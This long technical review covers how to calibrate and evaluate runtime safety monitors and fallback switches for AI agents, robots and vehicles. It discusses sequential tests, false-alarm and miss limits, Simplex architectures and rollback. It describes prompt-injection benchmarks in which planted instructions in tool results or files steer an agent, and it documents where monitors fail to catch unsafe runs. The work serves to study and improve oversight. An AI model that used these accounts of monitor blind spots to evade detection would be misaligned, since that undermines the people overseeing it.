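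Ville's inequality applies only if the ratio isn't expected to grow at any step of a successful run, and an estimation error can break this condition. Suppose we estimate from the calibration data that 15% of steps on successful runs get a bad label, but the true share is 20%. With the 15% estimate, a bad label multiplies the ratio by 4 and a good one multiplies it by 0.47. On a successful run, the ratio then grows by an average of 18% per step, so its expected value after ten steps is about 5 instead of 1. The inequality no longer guarantees that the ratio has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20.

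Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also calibrate the threshold. They set aside some successful runs, record the highest estimated ratio in each, and choose a threshold that limits false alarms with high probability. This false alarm guarantee holds for any score, even a poor estimate of the ratio, though a poor estimate means the monitor catches fewer failing runs. The guarantee now depends on the calibration set, as it does for Schirmer and colleagues' high-probability rule.

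This version also has a minimum sample size. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues split a 5% limit into a 4.5% false alarm rate and a 0.5% chance that the threshold was too low. Setting the threshold with this split takes at least 116 successful runs, in addition to those used to learn the ratio.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses an e-process that doesn't require learning a ratio. The e-process is built from bets on whether each answer will be correct, and the size of each bet is set before the outcome is known. The guarantee holds even if the bets are poor, but evidence then builds up more slowly. Because the method requires outcomes as it runs, it suits a series of tasks with checkable answers better than a single run whose outcome is still unknown.

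### The two methods on the same data

Schirmer and colleagues gave both methods the same scores and calibration data. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B attempted mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and a run counted as "safe" if the answer was correct. The other tests used harmful and harmless chatbot replies (FineHarm) and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies (Red Teaming).

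| Test | Source of the scores | Caught the most unsafe runs | Earliest alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Model trained to judge reasoning steps | E-valuator with the 1/α threshold, at low limits | Single threshold |
| FineHarm | Small model trained for this task | Single threshold | Single threshold |
| Red Teaming | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | E-valuator with a calibrated threshold | Single threshold |

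All the methods kept false alarms within the limit except E-valuator with the 1/α threshold, which exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on Mistral's solutions. This can happen when the ratio is only an estimate. The 1/α threshold's high detection rate at low limits therefore comes partly from extra false alarms. On the MATH problems, E-valuator with a calibrated threshold caught about as many wrong answers as the high-probability rule, and conformal risk control caught more.

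On average, the single threshold raised its alarm about halfway through a wrong solution, and E-valuator raised its alarm much later. One very bad score can trigger a single threshold, while E-valuator's ratio may need several bad scores to build up. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the average delay includes only the unsafe runs that each monitor caught, and a monitor that also catches difficult cases may catch those late. But the single threshold was also faster on FineHarm, where it caught more unsafe replies than E-valuator.

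Sadhuka and colleagues' own experiments, which covered six datasets and three agents, favour accumulating evidence. The table shows their results on HotpotQA with a false alarm limit of 40%.

| Method | False alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, randomised version of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
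| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The method in the last row is very similar to Schirmer and colleagues' single threshold, and it caught less than half as many failing runs as the calibrated ratio. But its false alarm rate was only 12%, well under the 40% limit, so the two methods were not compared at equal false alarm rates. A likely cause of the low rate is that the verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote its probabilities as text. If many runs share the same score, a small change in the threshold can flag all of them at once, so the threshold has to be set where the false alarm rate stays well below the limit. A learned ratio may therefore help developers with coarse scores more than those with fine-grained ones.

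The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests, monitors caught nearly all unsafe replies on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task, but less than 80% on Red Teaming. They also tested a score that needs almost no extra computation, the probability of the least likely token in each step of Mistral's output. With a false alarm limit of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong answers, while the separate verifier caught more than 90%. A model can assign high probability to every token in a wrong step, so this score may miss the error.

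Neither version of the single threshold accounts for scores that normally change during a run. *ReAP* (2026) uses, for robots, a threshold that varies over time, because gripping an object can look riskier than moving through free space even when both go well. Giving each step its own 5% limit would bring back the problem of repeated checks, so a developer who wants a 5% rate per run has to calibrate the whole set of thresholds on complete runs.

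### Good ranking and poor detection

Gao's audit, published in October 2026, tested whether monitors that rank cases well also work at a fixed false alarm limit. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results that tools return to an agent. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each case ten times at a temperature of 0.7. When the agent made its first request after reading the planted text, the monitors predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's instructions.

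Some monitors used the agent's internal activity, and another used the visible text, information about the task and forecasts from a larger model. Gao set the thresholds from the highest safe score in each of 100 calibration cases. In the test data, 75 cases had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both.

| Monitor | 5% limit: safe cases flagged | 5% limit: unsafe cases caught | 10% limit: safe cases flagged | 10% limit: unsafe cases caught |
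|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible information | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20%) | 22 of 38 |
| Internal activity, last token | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 (19%) | 20 of 38 |
| Both combined | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 (20%) | 22 of 38 |
| Internal activity, averaged | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The monitor in the last row ranked attempts best, scoring an unsafe attempt above a safe one 92% of the time (an AUROC of 0.92), yet it caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. AUROC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe attempts, whereas the threshold depends only on the few highest safe scores. For example, if every unsafe attempt scored higher than 92% of safe attempts but lower than the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that flagged 5% of safe attempts would miss every unsafe one.

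At the 10% limit, the other three monitors flagged 19% to 20% of safe cases. Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms in 75 cases would occur 0.17% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The calibration and test cases used different user tasks, and alarms were unevenly spread across tasks. At the 5% limit, every correct detection and both false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack.

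A developer can check for such a mismatch after release by applying an e-process to the monitor's record. Suppose reviewers confirm which runs were safe, and the promised false alarm rate is 10%. The e-process starts at 1, doubles after each false alarm, and is multiplied by 0.8/0.9 after each safe run without an alarm. If the true rate is 10%, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true rate is 20%, it reaches 20 after about 70 safe runs on average.

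Gao's results apply to sets of ten attempts, and detection varied with the number of attempts. The table shows results for the monitor that used visible information, with its thresholds recalibrated for each row.

| Attempts per case | 5% limit: unsafe cases caught | 10% limit: safe cases flagged | 10% limit: unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 14 (36%) | 9% | 64% |
| 3 | 6 of 31 (19%) | 13% | 74% |
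| 5 | 3 of 33 (9%) | 12% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 of 38 (5%) | 20% | 58% |

The highest of ten safe scores is usually higher than a single safe score, so allowing more attempts tends to raise the threshold. A developer therefore can't use a threshold calibrated on single runs for tasks with retries, or vice versa. Gao scored all ten attempts after they had finished, so the test doesn't show how a monitor would perform if it stopped the agent at the first alarm.

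Gao labels the AgentDojo evidence insufficient because it includes only 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the planned minimum of 40. Even so, a monitor that catches none of 38 independent unsafe cases has a true detection rate below 8%, with 95% confidence.

The monitors did better on single inputs. On a test of high-stakes requests, the combined monitor caught 64% of cases at the 5% limit and 74% at the 10% limit, with false alarm rates of 0.7% and 2.3%. Gao also found that training a refusal-predicting monitor for low false alarm rates could improve detection at the 10% limit even when it lowered overall ranking accuracy, but a similar attempt at the 5% limit made detection worse. Developers should therefore choose between monitors by their detection rate at the limit they plan to use.

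### Certifying a run with several stages

Some agents make a series of different decisions, each with its own calibration. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies a system in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. Each stage uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible labels, and the trajectory fails if either set leaves out the true one. If the stages fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both fail together with probability q, the risk of failure is

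p₁ + p₂ − q

The standard method, Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed failure rate between the stages without using q. With two stages, a 10% limit for the trajectory becomes 5% for each stage. The trajectory limit holds however failures at the two stages depend on each other, but the method is too cautious when the same inputs cause both stages to fail.

Li instead proposes auditing the whole trajectory directly, by counting how often either stage fails on new labelled data and calculating one upper bound on the failure rate. Li tested this with six open models on two datasets of network traffic. The average failure rate was 7.3%, and the direct audit gave an upper bound of 8.6%, compared with the Bonferroni bound of 10%. This took 3,500 test cases on one dataset and 1,376 on the other. With only 397 and 109 cases, the audit's bound was 12.4%, worse than the Bonferroni bound, which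 requires no audit.

An auditor who can't observe all the stages together has to combine separate bounds for each stage and for their overlap. In Li's tests, the combined bound was 9.9%, almost no improvement. With three or more stages, even exact failure rates for every stage and every pair don't determine the chance that at least one stage fails. In Li's example, each of three stages fails half the time and every pair fails together 27% of the time, but the chance of at least one failure could be 73% or 96%.

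Li also shows that calibration can fail completely in a new environment. When traffic classifiers calibrated on one dataset ran on the other, their label sets never contained the true label, even for a model whose top answer was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so operators could notice the failure without knowing the true labels.

These certificates limit how often the label sets are wrong, not how often an alarm is false or missing. Li notes that the failure rate can't be observed during use because it depends on the true labels, and that it differs from the rate at which the agent hands cases to a human.

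### Limiting misses

A monitor can meet a false alarm limit by never raising an alarm. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate on 48 versions of a monitor that predicts when agents will fail, and 25 of them raised no alarm on any test run. Their scores had only a few possible values, and successful runs often reached the highest one, so only a threshold above it could keep false alarms within the limit. On a customer-service benchmark, one version caught 84% of failing runs with a false alarm rate of 8.8%, but on another benchmark, SkillsBench, no version caught more than 25%.

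Schirmer and colleagues show that the same calibration can limit misses if the developer uses unsafe runs instead of safe ones. Let m̂(λ) be the share of n₀ unsafe calibration runs whose highest danger score never exceeds λ. Conformal risk control then chooses the highest λ for which

[n₀/(n₀ + 1)] m̂(λ) + 1/(n₀ + 1) ≤ ε

On the MATH problems, this kept misses within the chosen limit, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

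A limit on false alarms sets the lowest acceptable threshold, and a limit on misses sets the highest. Suppose the file-clearing agent's threshold must be at least 70 to keep false alarms below 5%, and at most 40 to keep misses below 5%. No threshold can meet both limits, and more calibration data is unlikely to close such a wide gap. The developer has to find a better score, relax one of the limits or use a different response for scores between 40 and 70.

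Schirmer and colleagues say E-valuator can control only false alarms, but a developer could swap its two hypotheses and require evidence that a run is safe. In the example with good and bad labels, each good label would then double the ratio and each bad one would divide it by three. The agent could be denied permission to delete anything until the ratio reached 20. If the ratio were computed from the true distributions, at most 5% of failing runs would ever get permission. But a successful run would need at least five good labels to get it, and only a third of successful runs would have it after five steps.

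Detection rates can also overstate safety, because these studies count an alarm at any point in an unsafe run as a detection. An alarm just after the file-clearing agent deletes "output" would count, even though the week's results are gone. For irreversible actions, developers should count an alarm as a detection only if it comes before the harm.

### When unsafe runs are rare

A developer needs at least 59 independent unsafe runs to certify that the monitor misses no more than 5% of them, by the same calculation as for false alarms. If one run in 100 is unsafe, the developer would have to label about 5,900 runs to find that many. With 20 unsafe runs, the developer could certify a miss rate no lower than 14%.

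One solution is to collect unsafe cases separately. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that check whether a self-driving system's stated reasoning matches its planned path. Only nine of the 100 paths in its main test set were unsafe, so the study added 15 more unsafe paths. Monitors based on language models flagged 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the model. Even 10 out of 15 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 42% to 85%.

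The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor misses, so adding unsafe cases doesn't distort it if they are about as hard to detect as real ones. However, the extra cases make alarms look more reliable than they will be in live use, as in the test of the vision-language driving monitor.

Developers can also create unsafe cases deliberately. *The Unexpired Plan* (2026), which describes a monitor for robot controllers, injects several types of fault, measures the miss rate for each, and weights these rates by how often each type occurs. The table uses invented figures to apply this method to the file-clearing agent.

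| Fault | Miss rate | Share of faults in the developer's estimate | Share of faults in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a renamed folder | 5% | 70% | 40% |
| Uses the wrong path | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Follows instructions hidden in a file | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **13.5%** | **30%** |

The monitor is the same in both columns, but its overall miss rate more than doubles when hidden instructions become more common. A developer who is unsure how common each type of fault will be can instead set a limit for each type, but this requires enough examples of every type. Neither approach covers faults that nobody thought to inject.

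Resampling can produce more unsafe runs from a known dangerous state, such as the moment after the agent renames "output". But fifty continuations from one state count as only one independent case of failure, so a developer with a limited budget learns more from a few continuations from each of many incidents.

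## When should control pass to a fallback if the risk is known?

Even if a monitor can calculate exactly how likely the current run is to end in a violation, whether it should switch to a fallback also depends on how fast the fallback can take over, what it can still prevent and what is lost by switching. Engineers have studied this decision mostly for aircraft, cars and robots, which may be moving too fast to stop by the time danger is obvious. Software agents can also reach states from which no fallback can prevent the damage, even though they have no momentum.

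### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such a switch is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple fallback that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. They note that a switch that always chose the fallback would be safe but would give up the capable controller's performance.

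The F-16 fighter has a system of this type for avoiding the ground, in which the unverified controller is the human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up, and it starts that manoeuvre when the predicted path, plus a buffer, meets the terrain. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system then recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

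The safety argument covers only the fallback and the switch, so developers should be able to replace the capable controller without redoing that argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property "separation" and warns that a common way of certifying such systems violates it. A switch based on a risk estimate also lacks separation because the risk depends on how the current controller behaves, so a developer who installs a new language model has to estimate the risk again.

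### The recoverable region

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but its brakes can't prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to distinguish states that break no rule now from states that can stay safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can take over from it and keep the system safe from then on. The set of all recoverable states, called the recoverable region, depends on the fallback. A fallback that can steer as well as brake may have a larger region than one that can only brake.

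For a car driving straight at a wall, the edge of this region is the stopping distance. At speed v and with maximum braking a, the car is recoverable if its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s with braking of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is 25 m. But a monitor that waits until the car is 25 m away will switch too late, because the car keeps moving while the monitor takes a measurement, makes its decision and applies the brakes. If this delay is τ and the speed stays constant, the monitor must switch while

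d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

A delay of half a second adds 10 m, for a total of 35 m. If the unverified controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay, the car travels slightly further and starts braking from 21.5 m/s, which raises the total to 39.3 m. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues apply the same worst-case reasoning to groups of robots. They shrink the recoverable region by the largest change that could happen in one time step, and switch when the state leaves the smaller region.

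Neural-network controllers can make the delay hard to predict because their outputs arrive at irregular times. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) therefore run the monitor and the fallback in an isolated part of the computer, with a guaranteed limit on communication time. The fallback can then also take over when the network misses a deadline.

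A larger margin protects against longer delays but causes more needless interventions. In a 1995 study to set the margin for the F-16 system, pilots flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt it was necessary. The designers concluded that a rescue would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said a single false rescue would probably make pilots turn the system off.

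### When the motion is random

The worst-case margin requires a limit on how far the car can move during the delay. If the motion is random, the distance it covers varies. Suppose this distance follows a normal distribution with mean vτ and standard deviation σ√τ, where σ measures the strength of the random disturbances. If the monitor triggers the switch when the car is m metres from the edge of the recoverable region, the probability that the car is outside the region when the fallback acts is

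P(too late) = Φ((vτ − m)/(σ√τ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table uses a speed of 20 m/s, a delay of half a second and a standard deviation of 2 m, and treats the 25 m stopping distance as fixed.

| Margin m | Distance from the wall at the switch | Probability that the fallback acts too late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 35 m | 50% |
| 12 m | 37 m | 16% |
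| 14 m | 39 m | 2.3% |
| 16 m | 41 m | 0.13% |

A margin that covers only the average movement fails half the time. Reducing the failure probability to 1% requires a margin of 14.7 m, with 10 m for the average movement and 4.7 m for the random part. If the delay doubles to one second, the two parts grow to 20 m and 6.6 m.

Under a normal distribution, no margin reduces the probability to zero, so the developer has to choose an acceptable probability. The fallback's actions can also have random results, such as when it brakes on a patch of ice, so switching to it replaces one risk with another.

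### A threshold from costs

Let r be the risk of continuing and r_f the risk that harm occurs even though the fallback takes over. Let C_h be the cost of the harm and C_s the cost of switching, which includes the value of the unfinished task. The expected costs are then

Continue: r C_h

Switch: C_s + r_f C_h

Switching is cheaper when r C_h > C_s + r_f C_h. Dividing by C_h gives the threshold

r* = C_s/C_h + r_f

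Suppose switching incurs a loss of 1, harm incurs a loss of 50, and the fallback's risk of harm is 0.5%. The threshold is then 1/50 + 0.005, or 2.5%. Including the fallback's risk, switching has an expected loss of 1.25. If the system's risk is 2%, continuing has an expected loss of 1, so the monitor should let it continue. If the risk is 5%, continuing has an expected loss of 2.5, so the monitor should switch.

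If the loss from harm is 1,000 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.6%. However severe the harm, the threshold never falls below the fallback's risk of 0.5%, because below that level, switching would make harm more likely.

The formula compares switching now with never switching, but a monitor that will check again can also wait. Suppose the file-clearing agent has a 10% risk of deleting an important folder, but its next command only lists files. If the monitor can recognise the harmful deletion before it runs, waiting leads to a switch in only 10% of runs. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 1.25, or 0.125, compared with 1.25 for switching now and 5 for never switching. Even if the monitor misses 10% of harmful deletions, the expected loss from waiting is only about 0.61.

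The monitor should therefore wait, even though the risk is four times the threshold, because the threshold applies only when the monitor has no later chance to switch. Some aircraft systems also wait when several escape manoeuvres are available. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular approach that starts the last available manoeuvre just before it would be too late.

### A fixed limit on harm

A developer can instead set a maximum probability of harm, whatever the cost of switching. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, adapt the Simplex idea to random systems in this way. Before each action, their supervisor calculates the risk q of accepting the action and then using the fallback for the rest of the run. It accepts the action only if

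S(1 − q) ≥ 1 − ρ

where ρ is the limit for the whole run, and S multiplies together the probabilities of staying safe at each step so far. Risks the system has already taken therefore count against the limit, even if nothing went wrong. With a 1% limit and S at 99.6%, the next action is acceptable only if q is at most about 0.6%. A separate 1% limit at each step would be much weaker, because the risks accumulate over the run.

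Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated room that had to stay between 19 and 21°C for six hours, with a decision every nine minutes. The unverified controller always left the heater off, and the limit was 1%. Each row gives the result of a million simulations.

| Controller | Runs that stayed within the range |
|---|---|
| Unverified controller alone | 0% |
| Fallback alone | 99.18% |
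| Supervisor choosing between them | 99.02% |

The supervisor kept the failure rate at 0.98%, just under the limit, while accepting 19% of the unverified controller's actions. The fallback alone failed in 0.82% of runs, which left little room for additional risk. The supervisor could not have met a 0.5% limit over the same period from the same starting temperature. Zhong and colleagues therefore guarantee safety only for as long as the fallback itself can stay within the limit.

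The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. In the earlier example, continuing is cheaper at a risk of 2%, but a 1% limit would require a switch. Switching is cheaper at a risk of 4%, but a 5% limit would allow the system to continue. A fixed limit makes more sense when the people who bear the harm don't benefit from continuing, or when nobody can agree on a price for the harm. Commercial aviation, for example, requires the probability of its most serious failures to be below one in a billion per flight hour.

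### Three meanings of "near a boundary"

A system may be close to an unsafe state, to the edge of the recoverable region, or to the risk threshold. The following example compares three cars approaching a wall, with braking of 8 m/s², a half-second delay and a risk threshold of 2.5%. The risks are invented.

| Situation | Distance from the wall | Time until braking is too late | Risk if the controller continues |
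|---|---|---|---|
| Parking at 0.5 m/s | 1 m | 2.0 s | 0.01% |
| Driving at 20 m/s, with a controller that has almost always braked in time | 36 m | 0.55 s | 0.1% |
| Driving at 20 m/s in fog | 100 m | 3.75 s | 2.4% |

The parking car is closest to the wall, but it is in little danger. The conformal monitors' robustness values measure this kind of closeness, so a low value alone is not a reason to switch to the fallback.

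The car at 36 m is closest to the edge of the recoverable region. A Simplex switch would brake almost immediately, because its guarantee must hold even if the controller takes the worst possible action. A monitor using the cost-based threshold would let the car continue, because it relies on evidence that the controller usually brakes. If that evidence is wrong, the car has no time left to correct.

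The car in fog has a risk close to the threshold, so a small error in the risk estimate could change the decision. But the car is far from the edge of the recoverable region, so the monitor can take a second or two to improve the estimate.

### Verifying the region beforehand or a plan at runtime

A Simplex designer can calculate the recoverable region before the system runs, or check during the run whether the fallback could still succeed. With the first approach, the monitor only has to look up whether the current state is inside the region. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), for example, designs a set of backup controllers in advance and activates one when the system leaves the main controller's region, before the system can leave the larger safe region. But for complex systems, the calculation may be impossible or yield a region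 much smaller than the true one, which makes the monitor switch too early.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check a specific plan at runtime, so they don't have to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. The system always stores one plan that it has already checked, and repeats these steps:

1. The capable controller proposes a command.
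2. The fallback adds further commands to form a complete plan, such as flying in separate circles until a human takes over.
3. The decision module simulates the plan and checks that it stays safe indefinitely.
4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays in place.
5. The system carries out the next command of the stored plan.

Every command therefore comes from a plan that has passed the check. If the system starts with a safe plan and the check is correct, the system stays safe even if both controllers make mistakes.

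The test used simulated F-16s that started in a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The collision-avoidance system used neural networks intended for encounters between two aircraft. The table gives the smallest distance between any two aircraft; the required separation was 1,500 feet.

| Number of aircraft | Neural networks alone | With black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
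| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but turned the aircraft much further from their routes than necessary. Black-box Simplex let the aircraft pass closer together while keeping the required separation.

The runtime check depends on an accurate model and must finish in time. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating 15 aircraft one after another on the same computer would run less than four times faster than real time. The aircraft tests also assumed that the model predicts the aircraft's motion exactly. For a simpler system of seven robots, calculating the full range of possible positions under bounded disturbances took about 2 milliseconds.

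In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues combine the two approaches in a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. They calculate separate recoverable regions for different path curvatures beforehand, which takes about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. At runtime, the monitor combines the regions for the curvatures ahead and checks whether the robot's predicted position is inside all of them. This took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 available.

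The robot showed how much a margin can depend on the model. In an idealised simulation, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, with deliberately injected steering faults, the results were very different:

| Look-ahead | Result on the real robot |
|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | Violations in every configuration, with deviations of up to 11.4 m |
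| 10 steps (0.5 s) | Three violations, all when the robot could switch between two fallbacks |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | No violations in 70 interventions, with a largest deviation of 0.68 m |

The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the robot needed a look-ahead 15 times longer than the theory required. If the 70 interventions were independent, the true failure rate at 15 steps could still be about 4%.

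### What a software agent can fall back on

Simplex needs a fallback that engineers can trust, but it is often unclear what that would be for a software agent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such methods to agents an open question, because an agent's failures come from its reasoning rather than from broken hardware or explicit logic errors.

Software has an advantage here because a monitor can hold a proposed command indefinitely before it takes effect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) uses such a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud systems, although its assessment of what a change means remains probabilistic. The monitor needs no reaction-time margin if every harmful command must pass through the gate and nothing else changes while the agent waits.

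Other processes may keep running, however. Suppose the file-clearing agent renames "output" to "build" at 17:50, and a scheduled job empties "build" at 18:00. A program that reverses the rename needs a second, so the state is recoverable with that fallback until just before 18:00. A human who takes 20 minutes to reply would be too late even if asked at 17:50. The monitor should therefore reverse the rename before asking the human.

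Halting is the simplest fallback, but it can leave a transaction half finished. If the agent has paused the backup service to free disk space, halting the agent before it restarts the service leaves the user without backups. The fallback's risk r_f therefore changes during the task. If halting has a risk of 3% during the operation and 0.5% afterwards, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 5% to 2.5% when the operation ends. In the ProbGuard tests, a warning that let the agent change its plan preserved more tasks than halting but prevented fewer violations.

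Rolling back is safer than halting when the agent's actions are reversible. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Planarian*, give the example of an agent that corrects a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the database changed. Planarian instead works as follows:

1. It saves the agent's local files and running processes at chosen points between tool calls.
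2. It records how to undo each later change to the remote service, and rejects any request that it can't make reversible.
3. To roll back, it undoes the remote changes in reverse order and restores the local state.
4. It tells the agent what happened, so that the agent doesn't act on outdated information or repeat the mistake.

This added 1% to 3% to the time agents took on system and database administration tasks. The prototype can undo only the database operations it supports, and it assumes that nobody else changes the same data in the meantime.

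Some actions cannot be undone exactly. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action compensable if a later action can produce an acceptable result, as when a shop refunds a mistaken payment. An email that reveals a password is harder to compensate for, because the recipient may already have read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and found that undoing outside effects such as payments or deletions was even rarer.

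A monitor can also refer a decision to a human, but it needs a default action in case nobody answers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows a deferred decision to end in a rollback after a time limit. That default is safe only if the rollback is still possible when the limit expires.

Human review also has its own risk. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If a reviewer performs equally well here, asking leaves 86.4% of the original risk, so r_f is 0.864r and the rule becomes

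r > C_s/(0.136 C_h)

If harm is 50 times as bad as asking, the monitor should ask only when the risk is above 14.7%. If a quick approval prompt makes asking a tenth as burdensome, the threshold falls to 1.5%, but the monitor will then ask more often. The testers' success rate fell to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, and at that rate the threshold would rise to 4%.

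## How should uncertainty near a boundary change the threshold?

The cost-based threshold in the previous section assumed a known risk, but a monitor has only an estimate, and the true risk may be on the other side of the threshold. For a single decision that can't wait, this uncertainty usually shouldn't make the monitor switch earlier, because the expected loss depends only on the average risk. The monitor should usually compare that average with the threshold, rather than the upper end of a confidence interval. Uncertainty matters when the monitor can gather more evidence, when a developer has promised a limit with stated confidence, or when one error will affect many runs.

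### The argument for ignoring the spread

If harm costs C_h and the risk r is uncertain, the expected loss from continuing is

E[r C_h] = C_h E[r]

where E[r] is the average of the possible risks, weighted by how probable each one is. In the earlier example, harm cost 50 and switching cost 1.25 including the fallback's own risk, which gave a threshold of 2.5%. If the risk is certainly 2%, continuing has an expected loss of 1. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the expected loss is still 1. The monitor should continue in both cases, even though in the second there is a 50% chance that the true risk is above the threshold. A more severe harm lowers the threshold, but it does so equally for certain and uncertain estimates.

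Medical statisticians have reached the same conclusion about treatment decisions. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a traveller choosing between two buses. Past data suggest a 70% chance of catching the train with the first bus and 67% with the second, but the difference is not statistically significant. The traveller should still take the first bus, because choosing any other way would mean ignoring the data. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* also argues that the choice between two treatments should depend only on their average net benefit.

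Waiting for statistical significance can also be harmful. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of 600 men in which a cancer model would spare a net 9 men in 100 a biopsy, compared with performing one on everybody. Showing a significant benefit at the usual 10% risk threshold would take a study four or five times larger. At a 5% threshold, even 250,000 patients would probably be too few. Doctors who waited for significance would keep performing unnecessary biopsies in the meantime.

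### Sixteen clean samples

This argument requires an average risk, which depends on the assumptions built into the monitor before it receives any data. Suppose the threshold is 2.5%, and a developer freezes the file-clearing agent just after it renames "output" and draws 16 independent continuations. None of them loses a file, and the judge that checks them makes no errors.

A prior is a distribution that describes how likely each possible risk seemed before sampling. For a common family of priors, called beta distributions, the average risk after k violations in n samples is

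(wm + k)/(w + n)

Here m is the prior's average risk, and w is the number of observations the prior is worth. A uniform prior treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so m is 50% and w is 2. After 16 clean samples, the average risk falls to 1/18, or 5.6%. If the prior is instead worth ten observations and has an average risk of 1%, the same samples lower it to 0.1/26, or 0.4%.

| Value compared with the 2.5% threshold | Result after 16 clean samples | Decision | Clean samples needed to continue |
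|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples with a violation | 0% | Continue | 1 |
| Average risk, uniform prior | 5.6% | Switch | 39 |
| Average risk, prior worth ten observations | 0.4% | Continue | 0 |
| 95% upper confidence bound | 17% | Switch | 119 |

The two averages differ because of their priors, not because one user is more cautious. Sixteen samples are too few to outweigh either prior. With the ten-observation prior, the chance that the risk is above 2.5% is only 4%, so even a developer who demanded 95% certainty would continue. With the uniform prior, the chance is 65%.

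The ten-observation prior is defensible if it comes from labelled runs in similar states. Under this prior, continuing was already the better choice before the 16 samples, so the decision depends on whether those earlier runs are relevant. For instance, if an attacker has planted instructions in a file, a history of ordinary clean-ups is weak evidence about the risk. The uniform prior is more suitable for a new agent in an unfamiliar situation, but its starting estimate that half of all runs cause harm is too high for routine work.

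The raw share of 0% is the hardest to defend because it would let the agent continue after a single clean sample. The upper bound needs no prior, but it is not an estimate of the expected risk.

### When a developer has promised a limit

Suppose the developer has promised a customer that the monitor will approve a state with a risk above 2.5% no more than 5% of the time, whatever kinds of state the agent encounters. The upper bound is then the right value to use. A state with a risk of exactly 2.5% produces 119 clean samples 4.9% of the time, so requiring 119 is enough to meet that limit. A monitor that uses the uniform prior and requires only 39 would approve that state 37% of the time.

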